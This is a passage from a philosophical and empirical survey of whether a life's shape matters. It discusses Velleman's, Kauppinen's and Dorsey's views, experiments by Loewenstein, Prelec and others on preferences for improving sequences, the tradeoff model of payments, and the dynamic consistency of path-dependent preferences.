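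Three of Velleman's cases help separate these explanations. In one, a politician behind a veil of ignorance, who does not know his own age, will have ten years of success and can choose whether they come in his thirties or his fifties. If later goods weigh more, he should choose his fifties. Velleman suspects that he would be indifferent until he learned more, because he cares whether success comes at the top of a ladder or the top of a chute. The trend explanation also implies indifference if the years before and after are equally ordinary, because his life would then have one rise and one equal fall whichever decade he chose.

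Another case compares two lives in which ten years of unhappy marriage are followed by lasting contentment. In one, the couple divorce and the person immediately marries someone else; in the other, the troubled marriage grows into a happy one. Every year is as good in one life as in the other, so neither giving later years more weight nor favoring an upward trend would rank one life above the other. Yet Velleman thinks the second is better, because the bad years became the foundation of the good ones.

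The second life may be better only because it satisfies more desires, since the person wanted the first marriage to work. To rule this out, Velleman supposes that throughout those ten years the person had an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending then satisfies one old desire and frustrates the other. Velleman still prefers the ending in which the effort to save the marriage succeeded.

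The lottery case works the same way. After years of toil, a politician either wins an election, which rewards his efforts, or wins the lottery and retires, which makes them pointless. His utility from then on is the same in both cases.

| Comparison | Later goods weigh more | The trend itself matters | Later events change the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good years in one's fifties or one's thirties, with no other information | fifties | no difference | no difference |
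| A mended marriage or an equally happy second one | no difference | no difference | mended marriage |
| An election win or a lottery win after the same hard years | no difference | no difference | election win |
| Mere sensory pleasure that slowly rises or falls over a lifetime | rising | rising | no difference |

If two lives with identical utility profiles differ in value, as the marriages and the lottery suggest, then no rule can rank lives correctly using only the amounts of momentary well-being and their order. Velleman himself reaches this conclusion. An agent who agrees with him can still have a decision utility, but she has to assign it to histories of events rather than to utility profiles.

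### What makes one story better than another

Velleman leaves open what makes a life story good. In *The Narrative Calculus*, Kauppinen (2014) proposes a formula. The value that an event gets from its place in the story is the product of three factors: how much it contributes to the person's present or later goals, how valuable those goals are, and how much she deserves success for using her abilities to pursue it. The value of the whole story is the sum of these products over its events.

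Suppose each painful counselling session in the first marriage contributes 0.5 towards a happy marriage, that goal is worth 10, and the couple's desert is 0.8. Then each session is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4. If the couple divorce and the sessions never help either of them again, the contribution is zero and so is the product. Kauppinen admits that there is no exact way to find these numbers, and offers the formula as a heuristic.

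Kauppinen denies that improvement matters apart from the story. Glasgow had asked readers to compare two years. One begins in loneliness and unemployment and ends with love and a good job, and the other runs in reverse. Glasgow stipulates that all the changes are due to luck. Kauppinen also feels that the improving year is better, but he says that even so, people want love and work throughout, which makes one year a story of success and the other a story of failure.

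This reply is less convincing in a case that Elizabeth Harman put to him. One gay man goes from social exclusion to acceptance and another goes from acceptance to exclusion, and neither does anything to cause the change. The first life still seems preferable. Kauppinen tentatively suggests that a person who identifies with a group may share in the group's story. But if a person's story can improve without any contribution from that person, his account has moved close to Glasgow's. Fletcher makes the same point using lives cut short by misfortune, some rising and some falling. He thinks the rising ones are better even when they are too short for a long project to succeed.

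Some philosophers accept that connections between events matter but doubt that stories explain why. In *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life*, Clark argues against giving narrative a central role, partly through a reading of Siegfried Sassoon's fictionalised memoirs. According to Fletcher, Clark thinks self-realization is what is valuable in these cases. A person who grows through hardship may have a better life even if no one could make a good story of it.

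### Dorsey's relational account

Dorsey agrees with Velleman that relations between events are what matter, and he treats the shape of a life as a sign of those relations, with no value of its own. Rising well-being, for example, often indicates that someone's long-term projects succeeded.

Dorsey first considers whether people's attitudes could explain why it is good for a life to improve over time. He compares O. J. Simpson, who went from football fame to prison, with an invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to fame as a basketball coach. Dorsey thinks Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks, even if neither man ever had a desire about the direction of his life.

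Dorsey then argues that a trend without such relations is worth nothing. On a "lost weekend", a man enjoys a football party on Friday, has a terrible hangover on Saturday and feels only slightly better on Sunday. On a "found weekend", he is hung over on Friday after drinking on Thursday, recovers a little on Saturday and enjoys the party on Sunday. If the days are worth (3, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 3), the agent who penalises decline scores the weekends 2.5 and 4, so she would give up more than a unit of pleasure to have the second. Dorsey sees no real difference between them. Glasgow accepts that the found weekend is better, and defenders of later weights are under pressure to say the same.

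The weekend example is a fair test of the claim that every rise is valuable, but it doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the direction of her life over decades. Dorsey calls that restriction ad hoc, and imagines people who come into existence on Friday and vanish on Sunday. But a preference can coherently apply to long stretches and not to short ones, just as someone can want a varied career without wanting every hour of work to be varied.

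In another of Dorsey's cases, two people are wired to machines that give them only sensory pleasure, which rises over time for one and falls for the other. He finds it implausible that the order could matter here. He also compares Jack McKeon, who managed baseball teams for decades before winning the World Series in his seventies, with John Riggins, a star football fullback whose career peaked at thirty-three. Riggins's momentary utility probably declined over his life, but thirty-three is a fitting age for a fullback to peak, and Dorsey sees no reason to think his life was worse for it.

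Since early success can be just as good as late success, the relational account does not favour any date as such and is consistent with Sidgwick's modest principle. Whether it is also consistent with adding up well-being depends on whether the value of the relations counts as part of momentary well-being. Velleman says it does not, because we judge how someone is doing now by present circumstances alone. Similarly, he says, we can rate a person's finances without asking about her health, even though money may do her less good if she is ill. So we can't find her overall well-being by adding a rating of her finances to a rating of her health, and he thinks the same is true of ratings of different years.

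Dorsey, who counts the value of the relations as part of the value of the moments themselves, replies that this assumes what Velleman needs to prove. In his view, a trophy was worth less to Simpson even on the day he won it, because winning it was the prelude to his downfall. He adds that both methods of accounting rank lives in the same order.

Brown objects that this accounting undermines the example of the equal lives, but considers one way to rescue the example. Prioritarians, who give extra moral weight to benefits for people who are badly off, can compare two populations with the same total well-being but different moral value. Dorsey could likewise say that the two lives have equal totals before any adjustment for relations. Brown answers that this description presupposes Dorsey's account and so can't be evidence for it.

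Brown is right about that, but the rescue succeeds for a narrower purpose. Momentary utility is the unadjusted quantity, judged by each period alone. An agent who accepts Dorsey's account can prefer one of two lives with equal sums of momentary utility. She is therefore not additive in the sense that matters to a decision model, even if her final scores can be called a sum.

### Preferences for falling and fluctuating paths

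None of these authors has shown that a rational person *must* prefer a rising path. A more modest argument is that she may prefer one. It starts from the view, often associated with David Hume, that reason tests only whether preferences fit together. She may not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but reason does not settle what she should want for its own sake. If so, a preference for a certain path needs only a coherent ranking, and it is easy to write one down for paths of any shape.

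| Scoring rule | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum plus half the net rise from first to last | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum plus half the net fall from first to last | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum plus a quarter of all movement, up or down | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

Each rule gives every profile a single number, so it cannot produce a cycle. Each also ranks a profile higher if one period gains a unit and the others stay the same. Coherence therefore does not distinguish the two rules, and someone who calls the first rational and the second irrational needs a premise about what is worth wanting. Economists have even less reason to object to the second rule, since the discounted utility model itself ranks (3, 2, 1) first whenever the discount factor is below 1.

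A coherent ranking may still seem arbitrary unless the person can give a reason for it. Many everyday reasons for wanting success early, such as having longer to enjoy the memory, are reasons to expect a higher total, so they don't support a preference between lives with equal totals. Other reasons do. A woman might want her best years to come while her parents are alive to share them, even if late success would make her just as happy. A mathematician might want early success because it would be a sign of genius, a possibility that Rosati raised with Velleman. Somebody else may think of old age as a time for letting go, and find a quiet decline more fitting than a late triumph.

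Variety is the obvious reason to prefer fluctuation. In a footnote, Velleman allows that a person may have reason to prefer great joys and sorrows to uninterrupted contentment, even if the total well-being is the same. He says there may equally be reasons for the opposite preference, and notes that the economist Amartya Sen favoured equality between the moments of a life. Velleman opposes only the view that there could be no reason for either preference, so his argument does not require one to be more rational than the other.

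The usual worry about the Humean premise is that it permits too much. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His ranking can be coherent, yet it seems irrational. Someone persuaded by this case will think rationality requires more than coherence.

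Preferences about paths can also pass a stricter test, which requires a person's basic preferences to rest on a consideration that others can at least understand as a reason. The man who doesn't care about future pain on Tuesdays has no such reason, since pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday. The woman who wants her parents to see her succeed has one, and so does the person who wants to have known both joy and sorrow. Velleman speaks of reasons, so his position fits this test better than it fits Hume's looser one. A preference for utility that falls over time, held for no reason, would pass only Hume's test.

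### Better for you, or reasonable to prefer

Showing that someone's preference is defensible does not show that the path she prefers is better for her. People often rationally choose what is worse for themselves, as when a parent gives up a career for a child. A rising life could also be better for someone who has no obligation to care that it is. The two claims are linked only if what a person wants helps determine what is good for her. If it does, a preference for decline could make a declining life better for her.

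Defenders of rising lives make different claims. Glasgow and Kamm hold that improvement is good for the person whose life improves, whether or not she wants it. Kauppinen and Dorsey think the benefit comes from the relations between events. Campbell's question about when a life's shape could benefit anyone is therefore a problem mainly for views like these, which are about what is good for people.

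Slote makes both sorts of claim. He says that the politician who succeeds late in life is more fortunate, and Piper (1986), in *Review of Michael Slote's Goods and Virtues*, describes his essay as a defence of the *rationality* of time preference. Nozick infers from what most of us would choose that more than total happiness matters. Velleman offers a life that improves over time as a plausible example of a better life, but claims only that there are possible reasons for preferring some patterns to others.

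The permissive argument concerns only what a person may rationally prefer, so an additive theorist about well-being can accept it. Suppose someone chooses (3, 2, 1) over (1, 2.1, 3) because she wants her best years first. The additive theorist would say she has given up a tenth of a unit of well-being, and Glasgow would say she has given up more. She can agree with either and still want her best years first.

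## What people choose between sequences of outcomes

Nozick and Velleman relied on guesses about what most people would choose. Since the late 1980s, psychologists and economists have asked students, museum visitors and people waiting for jury duty to make such choices. The choices were between sequences of outcomes, such as salaries, dinners and headaches, because nobody knows how to assign people momentary utilities directly.

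### Salaries, dinners and an unpleasant aunt

Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, surveyed people about jobs that differed only in when they paid. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) report in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* that 83 percent of those surveyed preferred a five-year salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000.

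According to standard economics, a worker should choose the falling salary over the rising one. If both change by $1,000 a year, she can save $4,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second, and spend those savings in the last two years. She then spends as much each year as someone on the rising salary, and at 5 percent interest she has more than $1,000 left over. Loewenstein and Sicherman tested whether people would change their minds once they understood this. *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) reports that they mostly didn't. Perhaps the respondents didn't trust themselves to save, or liked the recognition that comes with a raise. In either case, a preference for a rising salary is weak evidence about the shape of spending that people want, and weaker evidence about the shape of utility.

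Dinners are better for this purpose because nobody can save a restaurant meal for later. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about two free dinners, and 86 percent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in a month and the other in two months, 57 percent put the French dinner second. The same students answered both questions, so at least 37 percent of them chose the earlier date for the French dinner alone but the later date when scheduling both.

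The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. This is odd, because most people eat at home most nights, so "French dinner in one month" and "French dinner in one month, dinner at home in two" describe practically the same plan. Loewenstein and Prelec think that mentioning the second dinner makes people see a sequence, and that people want sequences to improve.

They also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago science museum to schedule two weekend trips to a city where they had once lived. On one trip they would stay with an irritating aunt who cooks badly, and on the other they would see former colleagues they liked.

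| Dates of the two trips | Put the aunt first |
|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 90% |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 52% |
| 26 and 27 weeks from now | 83% |

Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people care about improvement mainly when the events are close enough together to form a sequence. They also say that no set of weights on dates can explain the typical answers, because the answer to the second question implies that this weekend counts for more than a weekend 26 weeks away. But a small majority put the aunt first there too, which implies the opposite, so the argument applies only to the 48 percent who put their friends first. Even for them, it holds only if they would put the aunt first on any two neighbouring weekends in between. Frederick and Loewenstein raise the simpler doubt that people may just want to get the visit to the aunt over with, and might have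 said so if asked only when to visit her.

Another question concerned two coupons for expensive dinners. People with no deadline planned to use the second coupon after a median of 8 weeks, compared with 26 weeks for people who had to use both within two years. A deadline only removes options, so it gives nobody a reason to wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that the deadline gave people an interval over which to spread the dinners.

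The most direct evidence on separability comes from a survey that Loewenstein first published in 1987. He asked 37 Yale undergraduates whether they would rather have a fancy French dinner this weekend or next, eating at home on the other weekends. Loewenstein and Prelec report that 84 percent chose next weekend. The students then faced the same choice with a fancy lobster dinner on the third weekend in both plans. This time 54 percent wanted the French dinner this weekend. If preferences were separable, a dinner common to both plans would not affect the choice, but at least 38 percent of the students changed their answer.

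### Savoring, dread and adaptation

People may put the best event last because they enjoy looking forward to it, which Loewenstein and Prelec call savoring. Dread gives them a reason to visit the aunt first, because the dread then ends sooner. Both feelings can affect the timing of a single event, and they may explain why 20 percent of the Harvard students who preferred the French dinner put it off even when it was the only dinner.

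Adaptation could explain why more people put off the better dinner when there were two. People get used to how things are and then notice changes. If they also mind losses more than they like gains of the same size, a rising sequence feels like a series of gains and a falling one like a series of more painful losses. Loewenstein and Prelec distinguish two versions of this explanation. People might predict how each sequence would feel, or they might react to a decline in the described sequence as a loss, however it would feel in practice. On the first version, the falling sequence really does contain less momentary utility, as Feldman would say, but on the second it need not.

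There is some evidence against the first version. Frederick and Loewenstein doubt that anyone eating foie gras thinks about how much better it is than a dinner at home thirty days earlier. They cite an experiment by Novemsky and Ratner in which people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected the first to change how much they would enjoy the second, but it didn't. Frederick and Loewenstein also suggest that people extend sequences in their heads. People may expect a 5 after 2, 3, 4, or a 1 after 4, 3, 2, even if the experimenter has told them that nothing follows.

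Beliefs about careers can't be the only cause, because monkeys have similar preferences. In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, three monkeys preferred rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 to five equal rewards of 3.2, and preferred the equal rewards to 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three sequences total 16.

An aversion to decline from one weekend to the next doesn't explain the lobster result either. If the French dinner has a utility of 1, the lobster 2 and a meal at home 0, the agent from earlier sections who subtracts half a point for each unit of decline scores both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) at 0.5. With the lobster, she scores (1, 0, 2) at 2.5 and (0, 1, 2) at 3. So the lobster makes her more inclined to delay the French dinner, the opposite of its effect on the students.

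Gilboa's model allows for someone who enjoys change from one weekend to the next, and such a person would answer as the students did. To rule out this explanation, Loewenstein and Prelec added a weekend at home between each original weekend and the next, so that comparing neighbouring weekends could no longer produce the reversal. Among 51 museum visitors, 88 percent delayed the French dinner when there was no lobster, but only about half did when there was lobster. People seem to want the treats spread over the whole period, without a long dull stretch or all the good dinners at one end.

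### A model of improvement and spread

Loewenstein and Prelec's model compares each sequence with an even one that has the same total. For each period *t*, d(t) is the utility the even sequence would have delivered by then minus the utility the actual sequence has delivered. For example, the running totals of (1, 0, 2) are 1, 1 and 3, while those of the even sequence are 1, 2 and 3. So d(1) is 0, d(2) is 1, and d(3) is 0, as it always is in the last period. A positive d(t) means that the sequence has delivered less than the even one so far, so the remaining periods will be better on average than those up to *t*.

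The value of the sequence is then

V = Σu(t) + βΣd(t) + σΣ|d(t)|

where u(t) is the utility of the outcome in period *t*, and Σ means adding up over all periods. A person with a positive β (beta) likes improvement. The last term ignores the signs of the differences, so it measures how far the sequence departs from an even spread, and a person with a negative σ (sigma) dislikes such departures.

For three periods, Σd(t) equals the utility of the last period minus that of the first. The β term is therefore a weighted sum of the periods' utilities, like the bonus for gains and losses in the previous section, so only the σ term can violate separability.

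With β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2, the model reproduces the reversal:

| Sequence | d(1) and d(2) | Sum of d | Sum of absolute values of d | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.67 and −0.33 | −1 | 1 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.70 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 + 0 − 0.13 = 0.87 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 2.90 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 2.80 |

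Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that loss aversion explains the desire for an even spread. In their formula, each unit of positive d(t) adds β + σ to the value of a sequence, and each unit of negative d(t) subtracts β − σ. If people like improvement but dislike decline even more, then β − σ > β + σ > 0, so β > −σ > 0.

The values in the table don't meet this condition, since β + σ is −0.1. This person dislikes improvement as well as decline, although she minds decline three times as much. No other values of β and σ would work, because delaying the French dinner when lobster follows adds one unit to each of the two sums and so changes the value by β + σ. A person who wants the French dinner right away must therefore have a β smaller than −σ, the opposite of what loss aversion requires. Changing the utility of the lobster doesn't help either, because the condition stays the same if the lobster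 is worth more than 2 and becomes stricter if it is worth less.

Loewenstein and Prelec also explain the reversal informally by saying that both plans with the lobster improve overall, so a person can indulge herself on the first weekend without any sense of decline. But someone who likes improvement even slightly would still choose the plan that improves more, unless she is also impatient. A more general version of their model includes discounting, which could account for the impatience. In the simple version, the reversal requires her dislike of uneven spreading to outweigh her liking for improvement.

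To test the model, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 museum visitors to rate 30 sequences of five weekends on a scale from 1 to 10. Each sequence had one very pleasurable weekend, two moderately pleasurable ones and two boring ones. The best-fitting β was positive for 77 percent of the visitors, and the best-fitting σ was negative for 67 percent. The average β was 0.28 and the average σ was −0.13, which fit the loss-aversion reading but wouldn't produce the lobster reversal. The values for 42 percent of the visitors fitted the loss-aversion reading, compared with the 12.5 percent they expected by chance.

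When they treated a moderately pleasurable weekend as exactly halfway between the other two kinds, the average correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings was 0.52. It was 0.38 for the discounted utility formula, and only 0.08 if the discount factor couldn't exceed 1. The model underestimated how much people liked (1, 0, 1, 0, 2). They gave it their highest average rating, 7.32, while the model predicted 5.96. The steadily improving (0, 0, 1, 1, 2) got only 6.11. People seem to have wanted the best weekend last, but also something pleasant at the start and no two boring weekends in a row.

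A second study, with 57 visitors, tested separability more directly. Loewenstein and Prelec compared sequences of five weekends that were identical except that one weekend was either boring or very enjoyable. If people's preferences were separable, changing that weekend would not affect which arrangement of the other four they liked best. It did, and in 29 of 36 comparisons the ranks moved in the direction the model predicted.

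### Other ways of asking

In most of these studies people chose between ready-made sequences or rated them, which draws attention to whether a sequence goes up or down. Frederick and Loewenstein instead asked 100 people waiting for possible jury duty to distribute 30 films, 30 half-hour massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. In a similar study, 90 students at MIT distributed 20 headaches, massages and sushi dinners over five years. About half the sequences people made were flat, and the rest were split about equally between improving and declining.

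Headaches were a partial exception, since 56 percent of the MIT students put more of them in the early years. But people who took their headaches early were no more likely to save their massages for later, and the correlation between the two allocations was only 0.03 in the first study and 0.05 in the second. If most people had a general preference about the shape of their utility, it ought to show up in both allocations. Frederick and Loewenstein think that dread affects when people schedule headaches, while the timing of massages depends on how quickly a person tires of them. The flat sequences may not reveal much either, because people can divide things equally without much thought.

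When the question was about money, the preference for improvement often disappeared. Suppose one laboratory offered $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year for taking part in a study, and another offered $1,000 now and an unspecified sum in a year. 181 Princeton students said what sum would make the two offers equally good. Someone who liked rising payments might accept less than $2,000, but only four students did. The average answer was $2,711, so the students wanted about $1,711 more next year for giving up $1,000 now.

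The gap between choosing and pricing was largest in a question about eating three fluid ounces of ketchup. Among Boston residents waiting for a fireworks display, 81 percent of those who chose a date chose that day over the next day or three months later. Another group named the payment they would demand for each date, and only 14 percent of them asked for less to eat it that day. At Princeton, 73 percent of students preferred to do three unpleasant tasks in an order that improved, but students who named a price for the tasks didn't ask for less when the order improved.

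Prices aren't a truer measure of what people want, though. Frederick and Loewenstein say that a question about payment makes people think of interest rates and other uses for the money, which are reasons to take money early whatever shape of utility one prefers. Even when the question isn't about payment, people may not choose the sequence they expect to enjoy most. An experiment by Hsee compared four dinners rising in price from $20 to $50 with four that fell from $50 to $20 but were worth $10 more in total. Sixty-eight percent predicted that the rising sequence would be a better experience, but 51 percent chose the falling one.

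### Money with no stated source

The preference for improvement often reverses when the experimenter doesn't say where the money comes from. Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, describe two earlier studies with real payments that compared sequences such as $32 then $16 (falling), $24 twice (equal), and $16 then $32 (rising). In Manzini, Mariotti and Mittone's study, 80 percent preferred falling payments to rising ones, as did 62 percent in Gigliotti and Sopher's. When the choice was between falling and equal payments, 66 percent chose the falling ones in the first study and 40 percent in the second.

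These studies also used smaller sums than the salary survey and presented them in tables rather than column charts, so the missing label may not explain the whole difference. Duffy, Smith and Woods (2015), in *How does the preference for increasing payments depend on the size*, changed only the label. They offered 384 students imaginary six-year payment plans with equal totals, numbered from 1 for constant payments to 6 for the steepest increase. Some students read that the money was wages, and others that it came from a relative's lottery win. When option 1 was constant payments of $57,000, the average choice was 3.2 for wages and 2.5 for lottery money. Students also chose steeper plans for wages, on average, at every other payment size.

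Part of the reason may be that people expect wages to rise. Duffy and colleagues tested another explanation, that people forget how hard they worked and take low early pay as a sign that the work was easy. If so, the label should matter most for medium-sized sums. The gap was indeed largest at $57,000, but it was larger at $17,000 than at $37,000, which doesn't fit this well. A preference that depends so much on the word "wages" can't be only about when the money arrives.

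### The tradeoff model

Scholten and colleagues propose that people deciding about money weigh the total against how long it takes to accumulate. In their surveys, 71 percent of 429 Americans and 79 percent of 321 Britons preferred $1,000 in two years to $500 in one year plus $500 in three. If utility is proportional to money, no constant discount factor can explain this preference, for the same reason that (3, 0, 3) has higher discounted utility than (2, 2, 2) at every factor except 1.

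The tradeoff model gives each payment plan a *duration*, which is an average of the payment dates. The weight of each date is the total received by then, measured in utility. Taking utility as proportional to money, the split payment has delivered $500 by year one and $1,000 by year three, so its duration is

(500 × 1 + 1,000 × 3) / 1,500 = 2.33 years

The single payment has a duration of 2 years. A person chooses the split payment only if its total utility exceeds the single payment's by more than κ times the difference in duration, where κ measures impatience. If both plans pay the same total and utility is proportional to money, the person chooses the plan with the shorter duration.

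The duration is 2.21 for payments of 3, 2 and 1 in three successive years, 2.33 for three payments of 2, and 2.5 for payments of 1, 2 and 3. In the model, falling payments are therefore better than equal ones, and equal ones are better than rising ones. But if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, equal payments have a higher total utility, which can cancel the disadvantage of their longer duration. This would explain why people disagree about whether falling or equal payments are better but mostly reject rising ones.

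Unusually, the model counts a payment of zero as part of a plan only if the description mentions it. "£800 in two years" has a duration of 2, and "£400 in one year and £400 in three" has a duration of 2.33. If the descriptions also state the years in which nothing arrives, the durations become 2.5 and 2.25, so preference should shift towards the split payment. Scholten and colleagues tested this on 703 British residents. Most chose the single payment when the zeros were left out and the split payment when they were stated. Ordinary discounting can't explain the shift, because a payment of zero doesn't change a plan's discounted value.

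They then gave 520 people 26 choices each and compared how well several models explained each person's answers. When all the models started with equal odds, the average probability after counting the answers was 0.54 for the tradeoff model, 0.17 for discounting, and 0.16 and 0.12 for two versions of Loewenstein and Prelec's model. The gap was smaller among 239 Warwick students who had a chance of receiving real credit on their student cards, with averages of 0.36 for the tradeoff model and 0.29 for discounting. A separate comparison included random guessing, which explained the 520 people's answers second best, so many of them may not have had a firm preference.

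All of these choices concerned unlabelled money. When Scholten and colleagues fitted Loewenstein and Prelec's model to them, the results suggested that people *disliked* improvement and wanted an even spread. So the tradeoff model explains choices between payments well, but that is not evidence that people would rather see their friends before their aunt.

### The dispute over dominance

A payment plan *dominates* another if its running total is never lower and is at some point higher. Among plans with the same total, falling payments therefore dominate equal ones, and equal ones dominate rising ones. The usual reason for choosing the dominant plan is that a person who gets money earlier can keep it until later.

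In 2014 Scholten and Read reported that people's choices don't respect this principle. They offered people a choice between £75 today and £100 in a year. When they added £5 in a year to the £75, fewer people chose it, although the offer had improved. When people had to pay £5 today to get the £100 in a year, more of them chose it, although that offer had got worse. Scholten and Read explained both results by a preference for sequences that improve, since £75 followed by £5 is a decline and a small loss followed by £100 is a rise.

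A later experiment with 299 people at Zhejiang University of Technology in China made some offers both better and rising. Of those who could have 200 yuan in 26 weeks or 300 in 52 weeks, 82 percent chose the 200. When the smaller offer also included 5 yuan in week 25, making it a rising sequence, only 48.5 percent chose it. Adding 5 yuan in week 53 to the larger offer raised its share from 18 to 30 percent, although its payments now fell from 300 yuan to 5. If people preferred rising sequences, both additions should have had the opposite effect. The extra sums may have drawn attention to the amounts and away from the delays.

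The Chinese experiment compared separate groups, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose a dominated offer when shown the better one too. The Warwick students did face such a choice, and most of them preferred equal top-ups to falling ones with the same total. Scholten and colleagues call this a gross violation of dominance. But a student who expects to spend a large first top-up too quickly has a good reason to want equal ones. Dominance in money is a requirement of rationality only for people who can save without trouble, and it doesn't apply to utility, because utility can't be saved for later.

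### What such choices can show about rationality

None of these choices directly tests the additive view, because none of the experimenters held momentary utility fixed. Loewenstein and Prelec give the French dinner the same utility whether it comes early or late. But a student who looks forward to the dinner for two months has small pleasures that this number leaves out. Those pleasures may make the total utility higher when the dinner comes later, as in Feldman's argument about rising lives.

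Under Loewenstein and Prelec's definitions, a positive β could mean that people enjoy looking forward to things, without caring about the shape of their utility at all. A dinner in period *t* of *n* gives *t* − 1 periods of anticipation and *n* − *t* periods of recollection. Loewenstein and Prelec multiply the dinner's utility by each number, add up each set of products across all the dinners, and define improvement as half the amount by which total anticipation exceeds total recollection. This equals Σd(t).

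The lobster result has a similar explanation. Two rich dinners on consecutive weekends, like two plates of pasta, may be less enjoyable than two with a break between them. Because of such effects, Loewenstein and Prelec say that nobody has considered additivity normatively compelling. These effects are a good reason not to call the students irrational, but a sum of momentary utilities already allows for them.

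Varey and Kahneman came closer to the philosophers' question by asking about periods of discomfort lasting from 2 to 20 minutes. People strongly preferred discomfort that decreased over time, even when the total was the same. Discomfort is much closer to momentary utility than a dinner is, though participants may still have imagined feeling relief that the stated discomfort levels didn't include.

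The experiments are better evidence about whether people's preferences are consistent. Someone who wants a French dinner sooner when asked about it alone, but later when the question also mentions dinner at home, ranks practically the same plans in opposite orders. To be consistent, she has to change at least one answer, but it could be either, so the inconsistency is not an argument against preferring improvement. Frederick and Loewenstein propose that a person's true preference should reflect how she ranks her competing goals, not just which goal the question brought to mind.

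By that standard, the most informative answers come from people who have considered the choice in more than one way, and these answers conflict. Most people in the salary survey still wanted the rising salary after hearing the case for saving. But when 140 Princeton students said which order of the French and Greek dinners they preferred and which order they would pay more for, 131 gave the same answer to both questions, and about two thirds put the better dinner first.

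Nearly all of these people were also making plans they would never have to carry out. Someone who saves the best dinner for last has to keep passing it up until the end. Loewenstein and Prelec point out that a person who plans for improvement but repeatedly gives in to temptation ends up with the declining sequence she wanted to avoid.

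## Whether a preference for a certain path stays consistent as time passes

Temptation can lead people to abandon a plan to save the best for last, but even someone with perfect self-control might abandon it. A preference about the shape of a path compares early periods with later ones. Once the early periods are over, the agent can choose only what happens in the later ones. If she disregards what came before, she may no longer want the plan she made.

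### Before anything has happened

An agent can rank whole paths without violating expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. The theory requires her to be able to compare any two gambles and rank them without cycles. Very small changes in the odds must not reverse her preferences. And if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C, a condition known as independence. None of these axioms restricts what an outcome can be, so an outcome can be a whole path.

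An agent might value a path at its total minus the size of every fall. She subtracts a whole point for each unit of decline, while the agent from earlier sections subtracts half a point. She scores (1, 1, 3) at 5, (1, 3, 1.5) at 4 and (3, 3, 1.5) at 6. If she uses these scores as utilities for gambles, she is indifferent between (1, 1, 3) for certain and a coin toss between the other two, and she satisfies every axiom. The same method works for any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of paths.

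Independence resembles separability, but it concerns outcomes that exclude each other. If a coin lands heads, the agent never gets the outcome for tails, so it is natural to ignore that outcome when ranking the ones for heads. But she lives through every period of her life, and Gilboa (1989), in *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, argues for this reason that separability is much less compelling across time than across possible states of the world.

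### When part of the path is past

Suppose the first period is over, and the agent can choose between (1, 3) and (3, 1.5) for the remaining two.

| First period | Remaining periods | Score of the whole path | Score of the remaining periods alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 5 − 0 = 5 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 1 | (3, 1.5) | 5.5 − 1.5 = 4 | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 7 − 2 = 5 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 3 | (3, 1.5) | 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 |

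After a first period at 1, she prefers (1, 3), by 5 to 4. After a first period at 3, she prefers (3, 1.5), by 6 to 5, because (1, 3) would now begin with a fall of 2. But if she judges only the periods that remain, she picks (1, 3) in both cases. When the first period was at 3, she therefore abandons the plan she scored at 6 for one she scored at 5. The agent who subtracts only half a point per unit of fall would make the same mistake.

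Foreseeing the problem doesn't solve it. If she could also choose to start at 1 or 3, but knew she would later ignore the start, she could get only 5 either way. She would even accept 1 instead of 1.5 in the last period to have the later choice made for her, since (3, 3, 1) also scores 5. She can get the full 6 only if she takes her past into account when she chooses.

*Dynamically Consistent Intertemporal Dual-Self Expected Utility* (Mononen, 2024) makes the conflict precise with a condition called *history independence*, which requires that the ranking of two plans that begin the same way depends only on how they continue. Suppose that in the second period an agent ignores the first and prefers (1, 3) to (3, 1.5). If she is time consistent, she must already have preferred (1, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 1.5), and also (3, 1, 3) to (3, 3, 1.5), before the first period began. So an agent who ignores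 her past and is time consistent must have had history-independent preferences from the start. The agent who dislikes falls in utility doesn't have such preferences, so she must either take her past into account or be time inconsistent.

An observer who sees only her choices between the remaining periods could wrongly conclude that her preferences had changed, because she takes (1, 3) over (3, 1.5) on one occasion and does the opposite on another. As with the wine drinker, a single fixed ranking explains both choices. If the observer also recorded her utility in the first period, he could discover that she switches whenever it was above 2.

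However, any series of choices fits some fixed ranking of whole lives, because nobody reaches two choices with exactly the same past. The claim that an agent's preferences haven't changed is therefore informative only if it comes with a rule, such as subtracting falls in utility, that predicts what she will choose after a past the observer hasn't yet seen.

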